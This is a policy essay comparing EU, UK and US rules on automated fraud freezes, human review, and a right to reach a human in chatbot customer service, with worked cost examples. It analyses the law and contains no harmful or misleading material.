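Dun & Bradstreet also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a firm making this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. A national law can't automatically deny access whenever a firm has a trade secret. The same procedure would suit fraud models, because an official could check the bank's reasons without revealing them to a suspect. However, it is far too slow to help a customer who has to pay rent within days.

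### The data omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The amendment would have let a firm use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. But the proposal kept the right to human intervention after the decision, so our customer would have lost less than this criticism suggests.

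The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have rejected the amendment. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft compromise that appeared to keep the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The summary in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists many changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 therefore still applies unchanged. Parliament could revive the Commission's amendment, but it would have to persuade the Council.

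### Why the AI Act leaves out financial fraud

Most of the demanding duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. One such category covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except for systems that detect financial fraud.

The Act's preamble gives little explanation for the exception beyond a reference to fraud detection that EU law already provides for. Legislators presumably didn't want new duties to interfere with existing ones. There is also a practical case for the exception, because a bank may need to change its model within days when criminals change their methods, and a substantial change to a high-risk system can require a fresh assessment.

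However, the exception depends on a system's purpose, not its effect on people. If a lender refuses an honest applicant because its AI predicts she can't repay, the high-risk duties apply. They may not apply if the AI flags her as an impostor, even though she loses the same loan and may find the suspicion harder to disprove.

Removing the exception would do little to help the customer with the frozen account. A model that detects stolen passwords doesn't assess whether she can repay a loan, and the AI Act has no high-risk category for access to a bank account. Her rights under the GDPR don't depend on how the Act classifies the model.

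Public benefits have a separate high-risk category. It covers AI that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and it has no exception for fraud. A model that recommends stopping a parent's benefit because she seems to have emigrated probably belongs in this category. The answer is less clear for a model that only selects cases for investigators, since the agency could argue that the investigators assess eligibility. A system that only applies rules written by people generally doesn't count as AI under the Act, so if an EU country copied HMRC's match between benefit claims and travel records, these duties might not apply to it at all.

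Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The agency using it must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to check each decision or entitle the parent to ask for a check, and the evidence that reviewers with these powers catch mistakes is weak.

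These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the EU adopted the AI part of the omnibus on 29 June 2026. According to National Law Review, the omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for categories such as credit and public benefits.

### If a marketplace suspends a seller

Our customer might instead sell second-hand clothes on an online marketplace that suspends her account. The EU's Digital Services Act would require the marketplace to give her its reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. She would have at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff would have to supervise the decision on her complaint, and the marketplace couldn't make it by automated means alone.

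This right is simpler to use than the one in Article 22, because she doesn't have to show that the original suspension was solely automated or that it affected her significantly. It doesn't apply to her bank, which isn't an online platform, and small platforms are mostly exempt. It is also unclear how far the right covers suspected payment fraud, because it concerns suspensions over information the user provided that is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. That clearly includes an advertisement for fake handbags, but perhaps not an unusual pattern of payments.

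### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change isn't retroactive, so the old rule still governs a freeze imposed in January 2026.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Firms can automate most other decisions if they follow Article 22C, which requires them to tell people about each significant automated decision and let them give their views on it, get a human to intervene and contest it. Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations on what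 counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, so a future government could widen or narrow these rights without a new act.

The legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that people would lose the right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where the decisions used sensitive data. The industry body techUK supported the change because it would help organisations automate low-risk tasks, such as faster logins and initial credit checks. The login example is weak, because a faster login is hardly a significant decision and the old rule probably never restricted it. The charity's objection is stronger, though perhaps less so for frozen accounts than for other decisions, because a bank could often have relied on its contract with the customer to automate the decision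 under the old rule too. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks that people largely keep their rights and that firms still have substantial work to do to comply.

The new law lets firms use personal data for certain approved purposes, including preventing fraud, without first weighing the effects on people. But firms can't use this shortcut, called "recognised legitimate interest", for significant automated decisions. ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026), the regulator's draft guidance, suggests that a financial firm using automated decisions against fraud rely on ordinary legitimate interests instead. The firm then has to show that the processing is necessary and weigh its benefits against the harm to customers. A legal duty, such as preventing money laundering, can also justify automated decisions if they are a proportionate way to comply.

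### Would an employee's click be enough?

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives an example almost identical to our customer's case, in which an automated system freezes someone's bank account because of possible fraud. The ICO says this "can be" a significant decision because it affects the person's finances and may have knock-on effects. A freeze may barely affect a customer with three other accounts, but the ICO advises firms to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently identify the people a freeze will seriously affect.

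A bank might have more success arguing that its software made no decision. In the ICO's view, software that applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which types of card a shop accepts, isn't making a decision of its own. A freeze after five wrong passwords might fall under this exclusion. But a fraud model evaluates the customer's behaviour, so a freeze it triggers is a decision even though somebody at the bank chose the threshold.

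The bank could also try to avoid Article 22C by involving an employee. For this to count as meaningful, the employee should:

- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

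The ICO expects human involvement in every decision, so checking a sample isn't sufficient. If a bank's analysts review one freeze in 20, the other 19 customers keep their rights under Article 22C because no human was involved in their cases.

The review also has to come before the decision takes effect. If an analyst first examines our customer's account on Saturday morning, the freeze on Friday night was still solely automated. The ICO calls a later review at the customer's request "human intervention", to distinguish it from involvement in the original decision. The reviewer needs similar training and authority, and should consider both the data the system used and any new evidence, such as the wedding invoices.

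Under these definitions, Article 22C does not apply if an analyst meaningfully reviews the account before the freeze. The customer then loses the specific rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, even if the analyst made a mistake. Banks therefore have a reason to add an employee to the process and describe the involvement as meaningful, and a customer can't tell from outside whether that description is accurate. The ICO advises organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved, and the customer could ask a regulator or court to examine it.

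### Reasons, deadlines and secrecy in the UK

ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says firms should explain the individual decision rather than send a copy of their privacy notice. The bank should tell the customer which factors contributed, whether it used profiling, and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. When it informs her of the decision, it should also tell her how to challenge it. The draft advises firms to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may mean the system is faulty.

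As in the EU, the bank must act without undue delay and within a month, or three months for a complex request. A month is reasonable for a dispute about a credit limit but not for a frozen account that holds someone's wages. The customer's best argument is that "without undue delay" requires a much faster response when she can't pay her rent. She can also complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award compensation, though this also takes time.

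Article 22C has no exception for preventing crime, but section 50C, the equivalent rule for police and other law enforcement bodies, has one. These bodies can withhold the safeguards and tell the suspect nothing if, for example, this is necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

Banks face a similar conflict because the offence of tipping off can prevent them from explaining a freeze. But an employee can review the file without telling the suspect anything, so the need for secrecy is a reason to withhold an explanation, not a review. Section 50C separates explanation from review more clearly than Article 22C does, and an honest bank customer would benefit from the same separation.

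The ICO's guidance still appears to be a draft. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and the ICO expected to publish the final version in the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, refers to its "forthcoming" guidance on automated decisions. The criteria for human involvement are therefore the regulator's provisional view of the law. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will follow, probably not before 2027, and courts will have to take it into account.

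### If the bank closes the account

A bank that suspects fraud may close the customer's account. For contracts agreed since 28 April 2026, UK payment providers must generally give customers at least 90 days' notice and a sufficiently specific explanation. The notice period under older contracts is usually two months, which is also the general minimum in the EU.

These rules don't help with a freeze, because the bank hasn't ended the contract. They also have exceptions, including one for suspected serious crime. That exception makes sense for a launderer, who could use the 90 days to move his money, but it also denies a wrongly suspected customer the notice and explanation she needs to clear her name.

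### US federal law

An American customer with the same frozen account has to rely on a right designed for another purpose. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its main regulation, Regulation E, she can report an error on her account, usually within 60 days of the statement that shows it. The bank must normally investigate within ten business days. If it provisionally credits the disputed money, it can take up to 45 days in most cases and longer for some transactions. If it finds no error, it must explain its findings and let her request the documents it relied on.

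Errors include unauthorised transfers, wrong amounts and transfers missing from a statement, but not an account freeze. Someone whose money was stolen can therefore demand an investigation, but our customer made all three payments herself, so she has no unauthorised transfer to report. The act also makes a bank liable for losses if it fails to make a transfer that the account's terms required, such as her rent payment. But those terms usually let the bank restrict an account it considers suspicious.

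Regulation E doesn't require a person to carry out the investigation, but an automated investigation can still be inadequate. In July 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, fined Bank of America $100 million over its handling of prepaid cards for unemployment benefits. The Bureau found that the bank had replaced reasonable investigations with a faulty automated fraud filter and had frozen people's accounts because of it. Banks can therefore be penalised under US law for bad automation, but this fine depended on a regulator taking action and came long after people needed their benefits.

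Federal law generally lets a bank close an account without notice. If the bank then reports the customer to an agency such as ChexSystems, which other banks consult before opening accounts, she can dispute the report. The agency usually has 30 days to investigate. A dispute may help her open an account elsewhere, but it doesn't unfreeze her money.

### California and Colorado

California's new regulations seem to provide what federal law lacks. From January 2027, businesses that use technology to replace human judgment in significant decisions must notify people, explain how the technology works and generally let them opt out. Significant decisions include providing or refusing bank accounts and transferring money. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. This exception is sensible for fraud checks, because thieves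 could otherwise avoid them by opting out.

The regulations also let a business withhold information that would compromise its ability to resist fraud. This exception is easy to justify for a list of warning signs, but a bank could stretch it to cover any useful explanation. The greater obstacle for our customer is that California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That act covers most of what a bank knows about its account holders, so she probably can't use the new rights against her bank.

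Colorado passed a broader law on AI in 2024. It would have let people appeal harmful decisions about financial services and other important matters, with human review where technically feasible. The law exempted most anti-fraud technology unless the technology made an important decision or was a substantial factor in one. This exemption is better drawn than the EU's exception for fraud detection because it depends on what happens to the customer. However, banks could satisfy the law by following equivalent rules from their own regulators.

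Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a version that covers automated decisions more narrowly and starts on 1 January 2027.

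## Does a right to speak to a human fix automated customer service?

When a bank freezes an account, most customers first open the app and look for somebody to talk to, rather than make a legal claim. Suppose a customer whose rent is due on Monday types "my account is frozen" into her bank's chat window and gets a page about forgotten passwords. She types "agent", and the chatbot asks her to describe the problem again. If she eventually reaches an employee, he may see only a note that the account is under review, and he may be unable to lift the freeze.

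California has passed a law that should make it easier for customers to reach a person, and New York City has proposed a similar rule. Neither guarantees that the person they reach will review an automated decision or have the authority to change it.

### How bad is the problem?

Lawmakers have better evidence that people dislike customer-service bots than of how often the bots leave them without help. *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the state's bill, says of chatbots that "everybody hates them". It cites a poll in which 70% of Americans found automated phone systems frustrating. It also cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but only about 23% of all respondents would wait more than five minutes.

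Whether the customer gets her refund matters more than how frustrated she is. According to Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules*, New York officials relied on older research by the consultancy Gartner that found chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Today's AI agents probably do better at both. The gap is still plausible because a return usually follows a simple rule, while a billing dispute often starts with a mistake in the company's own records.

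Delay can also do more harm than the original problem. The labour unions that supported California's bill cited people who can't reach a pharmacist and workers who lose hours over a simple question about an appointment or prescription.

### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the US. It protects individuals whose account address is in California, wherever the company is based, and covers both chatbots and traditional phone menus.

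A company may not claim that its chatbot is human. If a reasonable person would probably mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must clearly disclose that the chatbot is a machine.

During regular business hours, the company must also give customers a simple way to ask for a human, such as a menu option or a common phrase. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. Once she is talking to someone, the company must try not to put her on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total.

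These limits offer little help in an emergency. If the bank's customer service runs from Monday to Friday, a customer whose account freezes on Friday evening can't insist on speaking to a person until Monday. The bank could then book a call for Tuesday morning, after her rent is due.

The law also covers only paid services and excludes those with a free option, so it does not help someone locked out of a free email account. A bank account without fees might not count either, although the California Bankers Association opposed the bill and presumably expected it to apply to banks.

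Several kinds of organisation are exempt:

- hospitals, for communications connected with health care, including bills;
- consumer reporting agencies;
- telephone and water companies that comply with their own regulator's service rules.

Because of the second exemption, AB 1609 won't help people who have lost a bank account to reach a person at an agency such as ChexSystems.

The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour. The law doesn't require companies to open new channels, so a company without a phone line needn't add one if customers can promptly reach an employee another way. It also excuses failures caused by emergencies, power cuts and computer outages.

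Only public prosecutors can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, so 100 violations would cost a company at most $995,000, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest business covered. The act gives customers no right to sue, but National Law Review notes that they may still try to sue over a violation under California's general unfair competition law.

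A prosecutor would need to show more than one call answered late to win a case. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to achieve compliance. This protects a company that plans sensibly but sometimes answers calls late. It may also protect a company that plans for too few staff, if a court accepts its budget as commercially reasonable.

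The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support on the company's behalf. It doesn't require this person to know what the customer has told the chatbot or to be able to reverse anything the chatbot did.

### Did the objections hold up?

The original bill would have required companies to provide a live representative within five minutes, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), the bill's author. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called these time limits too rigid, but accepted that customers can find it hard to reach a person. Legislators later raised the limit to 15 minutes and added the appointment option.

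The California Chamber of Commerce and 18 other business groups still opposed the 10 June version. CalChamber (2026) argued that a fixed time limit pushes employees to value speed over care, and that companies would have to employ enough staff all day to cover their busiest hour. It also wanted companies to remain free to take urgent calls first.

Much of the argument about staffing fails if companies can offer callback appointments. Suppose a company normally gets 60 requests an hour for a person, and each takes an employee ten minutes. Twelve employees can handle 72 requests an hour. If 120 arrive in one hour, the company would need 20 employees to handle them all within that hour. With appointments, the same twelve can handle 72 and call the other 48 people back over the next four hours, because at the normal rate they have time for 12 extra calls an hour.

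Appointments also let a company put someone whose card has been stolen ahead of someone asking about a delivery. But the law doesn't require this, so a company could comply by booking appointments in the order customers request them.

The Chamber's concern about speed is harder to dismiss. A manager who has to report how many customers waited over 15 minutes may well press employees to finish calls quickly, and hurried employees are less likely to open the file and find the chatbot's mistake. The act requires companies to report waiting times, which are easy to count, but leaves the quality of the answers up to them.

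Legislators met several of the Chamber's demands. The final text defines Californian customers by their account address and expressly excuses power shutoffs and outages. The Chamber also wanted the first penalty capped at $2,500 and imposed only after a chance to fix the problem, but legislators kept the higher amounts.

They also left open the Chamber's question of whether a company could connect the customer to any live representative within the 15 minutes, or only to someone qualified to resolve her problem, such as a fraud specialist. The final definition of an agent suggests that any customer service employee would be enough. A bank could therefore meet the requirement by connecting our customer within 14 minutes to an employee who reads her the note that her account is under review.

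Zbur had promised more than that, saying Californians deserve "a real human who can understand their situation and help solve the problem". The bill's sponsor, District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, is a union with an interest in keeping customer-service jobs, but its allies also raised the quality of help, contrasting chatbots with qualified employees who can handle complex issues. Committee staff defended the bill more modestly, saying it doesn't ban chatbots and only requires companies to provide access to a person. An earlier version would also have required a complaints process for customers who couldn't get help from an employee, but legislators dropped that requirement.

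### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule that would treat certain automated customer service as a deceptive or unconscionable trade practice. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city if technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. A small shop with a chatbot would have to comply, whereas California's law doesn't apply to a company with $400 million in revenue.

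The company would have to let customers reach a person in a single step, such as pressing a button or saying a word. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) adds that the company couldn't make them go through more automated steps or justify their request first. If nobody is available or the wait is unreasonably long, the company could instead tell customers how else to get help, for example by phone, email or leaving a message with a stated time for a reply. The New York proposal has no equivalent of California's 15 minutes.

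The proposal sets stricter standards for the quality of answers than California's law does. A company that advertises customer service could break the rule by "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't address their question, or by giving them irrelevant or wrong information. The chatbot in the opening example, which answered a question about a frozen account with advice about passwords, might eventually break this rule.

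Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. This objection is fair when a customer dislikes a correct answer, but weaker for refunds, because the company's records show whether it sent the money.

Companies would also have to keep records for three years. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, the records would have to show whether the system offered a transfer, whether the customer used it and what happened next. An inspector could use them to find a company whose "agent" button doesn't connect customers to anyone, but they would be much less useful for identifying employees who answer promptly and have no power to help.

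Penalties would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for a third violation, and companies might have to compensate customers. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the rule would not apply to national banks or airlines because they fall under federal jurisdiction. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* treats whether it would cover banks as an open question. If national banks and airlines are exempt, the rule would cover neither the frozen account nor a case like Moffatt's against Air Canada.

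WilmerHale's November article *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) still describes the chatbot rule as a proposal. Sundaram gives 19 November as the date of the public hearing, but The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December, so the city may have postponed it.

### The Dutch reading of EU law

Dutch regulators think EU law already limits fully automated customer service. Dutchcowboys, a Dutch technology site, reports that the country's data protection and consumer authorities oppose replacing customer service staff entirely, after receiving complaints about chatbots that give wrong answers or agree with customers without helping them. The site says the right to speak to a person comes from the Digital Services Act, under which people must be able to choose a means of communication that isn't fully automated.

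Like the act's complaints procedure, this rule would help a customer dealing with the marketplace where she sells second-hand clothes, but probably not with her bank or a shop that sells its own shoes. The regulators' view that customers should always have the option of speaking to a person is broader than this part of the act.

| | California | New York City | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
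| Status | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Proposal in November 2026 | In force |
| Who must comply | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue, with exemptions | Businesses of any size, perhaps excluding national banks and airlines | Online intermediaries |
| Time to reach a person | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Must that person be able to change the decision? | No | No | Not under the rule on contact |

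According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, Colorado's new rules let consumers ask for meaningful human review of certain harmful automated decisions where this is commercially reasonable, although a court order temporarily restricts enforcement. Consumers can therefore ask the company to reconsider the decision itself, which California's right to a phone call does not allow.

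### When should the chatbot hand over?

The simplest trigger for a transfer to a person is a request from the customer. If she types "agent", "human" or "let me talk to someone", the software should transfer her without asking why. Many customers won't think to ask, or will assume that nobody is there, so the software also needs a trigger for when it fails to solve the problem. PYMNTS reports that the software company Salesforce lets firms set its AI agent to offer a person after a fixed time without a resolution.

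The length of a chat is a crude measure of whether a customer needs a human, since a slow typist may take ten minutes even when the conversation is going well. Repeated questions are a better sign. A shop could transfer the customer to a person after she has rephrased the same request twice, or after a tool call has returned an error.

Neither trigger would have helped Robert Brown, whose conversation seemed to end well. Software that checks a chatbot's promises against payment records could catch such cases if it also alerted an employee.

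Some requests are better sent straight to a person. Suppose each attempt with a chatbot takes the customer six minutes and each case takes an employee ten. At the Gartner rates, sending 100 billing disputes to the chatbot first would resolve 17 and save employees 170 minutes, but the other 83 customers would spend 498 minutes on failed conversations. Doing the same with 100 returns would save employees 580 minutes and waste 252 minutes of customers' time. A shop with these results could reasonably try the chatbot first for returns and skip it for billing disputes.

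Urgency can justify the same shortcut even when the chatbot usually succeeds. A customer who reports a stolen card or can't pay her rent has much more to lose from six wasted minutes, or from waiting until the next day for an appointment, than one who wants to exchange a pair of shoes.

### What should the employee receive?

If the employee can't see the earlier conversation, the customer has to repeat everything and may leave out an important detail because she thinks she has already given it. The transfer should therefore include her messages, any documents she has sent, the AI agent's tool calls and their results, and the reason for any decision.

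Two large suppliers advertise something close to this. Salesforce says the employee opens the same console that the AI agent used, and Genesys, which sells call-centre software, says its system can pass the full history to a person. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't show how many firms use the features or whether customers get the right result.

A short summary written by the AI agent would save the employee time but could also repeat the agent's mistake. In the Toronto car sale, an employee who read only "customer accepted our offer of C$27,162.79" would have had no reason to suspect that the figure was the customer's debt. To catch the mistake, she would need to see where the figure came from.

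How firms pay for customer-service software can affect how readily it transfers customers to a person. Since May 2026, Zendesk, another supplier, has counted and charged for conversations that a person finishes separately from those its AI completes. A shop that pays less when an employee takes over has less reason to hide the button for reaching one. But the supplier earns more if its AI keeps the customer, so the shop should decide when to transfer customers and check how those conversations end.

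### What can the employee change?

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that human representatives will solve customers' problems if they have to follow a script or lack authority. The Moffatt and Brown cases support his point. Both customers reached employees who acknowledged a problem with the chatbot, but the companies still refused to pay, so a right to speak to a human would not have helped them.

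A simple calculation shows how much authority matters. Suppose 70% of customers with a valid complaint reach a person, 80% of those people have the information they need, and 60% of the informed employees can correct the mistake. If these chances are independent, the share of customers who get a correction is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 34%

A law that raises access from 70% to 95% brings the total to 46%. If access stays at 70% but the company gives 90% of informed employees the power to correct mistakes, the total is 50%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, better access doesn't help a customer who reaches an employee who can't change the outcome.

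A shop can easily give its employees authority over small refunds. It could let everyone in customer service refund up to €100 without asking a manager, which would settle the dispute over the €80 shoes in one conversation. The shop would lose some money to mistakes and dishonest claims, but it could track those losses in its own records and lower the limit if necessary.

A frozen bank account needs more care, because a thief who has the customer's password can also ask for a human and may have a convincing story about three wedding suppliers. If everyone in the call centre could lift a freeze, the thief would only have to persuade the least experienced employee. The Chamber was right that checking a customer's identity can require documents and extra security, and that a secure online channel may be better for this than a phone call.

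The first employee could instead confirm who the customer is, collect the invoices and pass the case to a fraud analyst who has the authority to release the account. The bank would also need to give the customer a deadline for the analyst's decision. California's one-hour limit on holds and escalation queues would cover her time waiting on the line, but if the employee ends the call and promises an answer later, AB 1609 does not limit how long the bank may take to decide.

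## Which decisions should wait for a person?

A fraud analyst who can lift an account freeze usually sees the case only after the customer has lost access to her money. If the bank required an analyst to approve every freeze first, fewer honest customers would miss rent payments, but thieves would have more time to empty accounts. Whether a decision should wait for a person depends on how long it can wait, how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo the mistake, what the person could add, and who bears the consequences of errors.

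The size of the harm depends on the person as well as the sum. Going without €80 for a month is a nuisance to one customer but leaves another unable to pay the electricity bill. Some harms are also much harder to undo than others. A bank can make a delayed payment the next day, but it can rarely get a scam payment back. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that UK banks recovered only 16% of the value of the scam claims they had to repay. A benefits agency can pay arrears, but a parent who took out a loan in the meantime still owes the interest.

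A customer at a till needs an answer within seconds, but a benefits agency can usually wait a month before it stops a weekly payment. Waiting is pointless if the reviewer would learn nothing new, for example if an analyst only rereads the data behind the score.

These considerations determine whether a review is worth its cost. Whether the law can let the firm decide when to review a decision depends on who bears the losses from errors. A shop that wrongly refuses a refund keeps the money, so it has little financial reason to look for such mistakes.

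### Three positions

One position is that a person should review every significant decision before it takes effect. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, takes roughly this view of money leaving an account. Public Law Project, a UK legal charity, comes close to this position for decisions in general. It wanted to keep the right not to have a computer make significant decisions, though that right always had exceptions.

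The case for prior review is that the firm or agency chose to use the software, so it should establish the facts before it takes away someone's money. Otherwise the person affected has to find the mistake, gather documents and wait. Prior review also protects people who never appeal because they are ill, don't understand the letter or assume they would lose. In the Child Benefit case, a check of tax records would have spared 5,327 parents a suspension. But if reviewers approve whatever the software proposes, people wait longer for the same result.

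Others would let software decide alone if people can appeal to a person afterwards. The UK's 2025 data act takes this approach to most decisions that don't use sensitive data, and the industry body techUK supports it. Reviewers can then spend their time on cases where somebody has noticed a mistake, and the person appealing often brings new evidence, such as an invoice. With ten hours of analysts' time, a bank could spend 12 minutes on each of 50 complaints or 36 seconds on each of 1,000 alerts. The argument is weaker when few people appeal, or when the harm is irreversible by the time they do.

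The last position is that firms should choose their own methods if they pay for their errors. A bank that loses £1,000 whenever it misses a scam has good reason to use analysts where they help and software where it does better. It can also change its methods as fast as criminals change theirs. A law that required human review might lead it to hire people who approve the software's decisions without checking them.

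Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* quotes the group's policy director, Rocio Concha, as saying that the right financial incentives for banks work. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator agrees, but it also plans to make firms apply the repayment rules more consistently. Both support holding firms liable, but neither argues for giving them complete freedom over their methods. Banks and insurers at the Bank of England's roundtables came closer to arguing for that freedom. Several preferred testing and limits over involving a person in every decision, though they did not offer to pay for every mistake.

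### What happened when UK banks had to repay scam victims?

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to repay most victims of authorised scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. They may deduct up to £100, and they can refuse a customer who did not take enough care. The rule covers domestic transfers, but not payments to crypto exchanges and usually not transfers between a customer's own accounts. Frontier Economics reports that members of the earlier voluntary code repaid 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while most other firms repaid far less.

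Frontier Economics, which evaluated the rule for the PSR, estimates that the value of scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. The share of losses that banks repaid rose from 54% to 65%. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

The liability rule changed what some firms did. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code reviewed its controls under its chief executive, introduced new models and began holding riskier payments. It called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Receiving banks, which now had to pay half, did more to find accounts that criminals use to collect money.

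The rule's share of the fall in fraud is less certain. The evidence doesn't fully support the PSR's claim that the policy caused the whole reduction of nearly 35,000 scams a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates, as one would expect if liability reduced fraud, but firms that had an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway. International scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by about 8,700 cases a year, perhaps partly because criminals switched to them.

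The evaluation also covers only the first year, so it misses many investment scams, which victims may take more than a year to report. According to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026), repayments reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the rule began. That total depends on when banks close claims, so it doesn't show that fraud was rising again.

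Banks probably stopped more genuine payments too, but nobody knows how many. Firms told Frontier Economics that they had added warnings, questions, delays and freezes, and one said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". None supplied comparable figures for held payments or false alarms. Some signs are reassuring. The Financial Ombudsman Service received few complaints about delays, and one firm said it was now stopping fewer genuine payments than at first. Delays may be worse for businesses, because a held payment can leave their staff without wages.

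The estimated net benefit leaves out these costs. If each wrongly delayed payment costs the sender £10 in time and trouble, 1.7 million such payments a year would cancel out the lower estimate of the benefit.

The rule also gives banks a reason to block too many payments. Suppose a customer wants to send £2,000, and a wrong block would cost the bank £10 and the customer £40. The sending bank would pay £1,000 towards a missed scam, so if it considers only its own costs, it should block the payment when the probability of fraud is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. With everyone's costs included, the threshold is 50/2,050, or about 2.4%. Blocking payments between these two levels saves the bank money but costs its customers more. Liability for scams is therefore a good reason to let banks decide how to catch them, but not to let banks decide how long an honest customer stays blocked.

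### Holding a payment while the bank makes contact

A short hold can prevent a scam without refusing an honest payment. UK law has allowed longer holds on suspicious payments since 30 October 2024. Suppose a customer orders a £2,000 transfer to a new payee on Thursday morning and the bank's model flags it. The procedure is then as follows:

1. By the end of Friday, the next business day, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect that someone else has deceived her or acted dishonestly.
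2. It tells her about the delay and contacts her, or someone else who can help, such as the police.
3. It asks why she is paying and how she found the payee, then decides whether to make the payment.
4. It ends the delay as soon as it has finished these enquiries, and at the latest by the end of the fourth business day, which is the following Wednesday.

Banks need reasonable grounds to hold a payment, which should stop them from holding every payment to a new payee as a precaution. The FCA says a bank may also have to compensate the customer for costs the delay causes, which might include a late rent fee. Banks would then pay part of the cost of false positives. The rule allows banks to hold payments but, as the FCA points out, doesn't require them to.

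Holding a payment gives a victim time to think, but PSR's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* warns that slowing legitimate payments has economic and social costs. A conversation with the customer probably matters more than the delay. Banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to speak to customers directly, which they called "breaking the spell".

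Employees can miss signs of a scam even when they handle a transaction themselves. PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a $390,000 scam. The suit alleges that employees of the US bank PNC missed warning signs in two transactions on consecutive days. These are only allegations, but they illustrate why a bank should give its staff specific questions to ask and the power to stop a payment.

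### Which cases are worth a review?

A bank should send a case to a person when a review is expected to reduce error costs by more than the review costs. As before, p is the probability of fraud, L the loss from a missed fraud and C the cost of a wrong block. Let r be the cost of a review, m the share of frauds the reviewer lets through, and w the share of honest payments the reviewer blocks.

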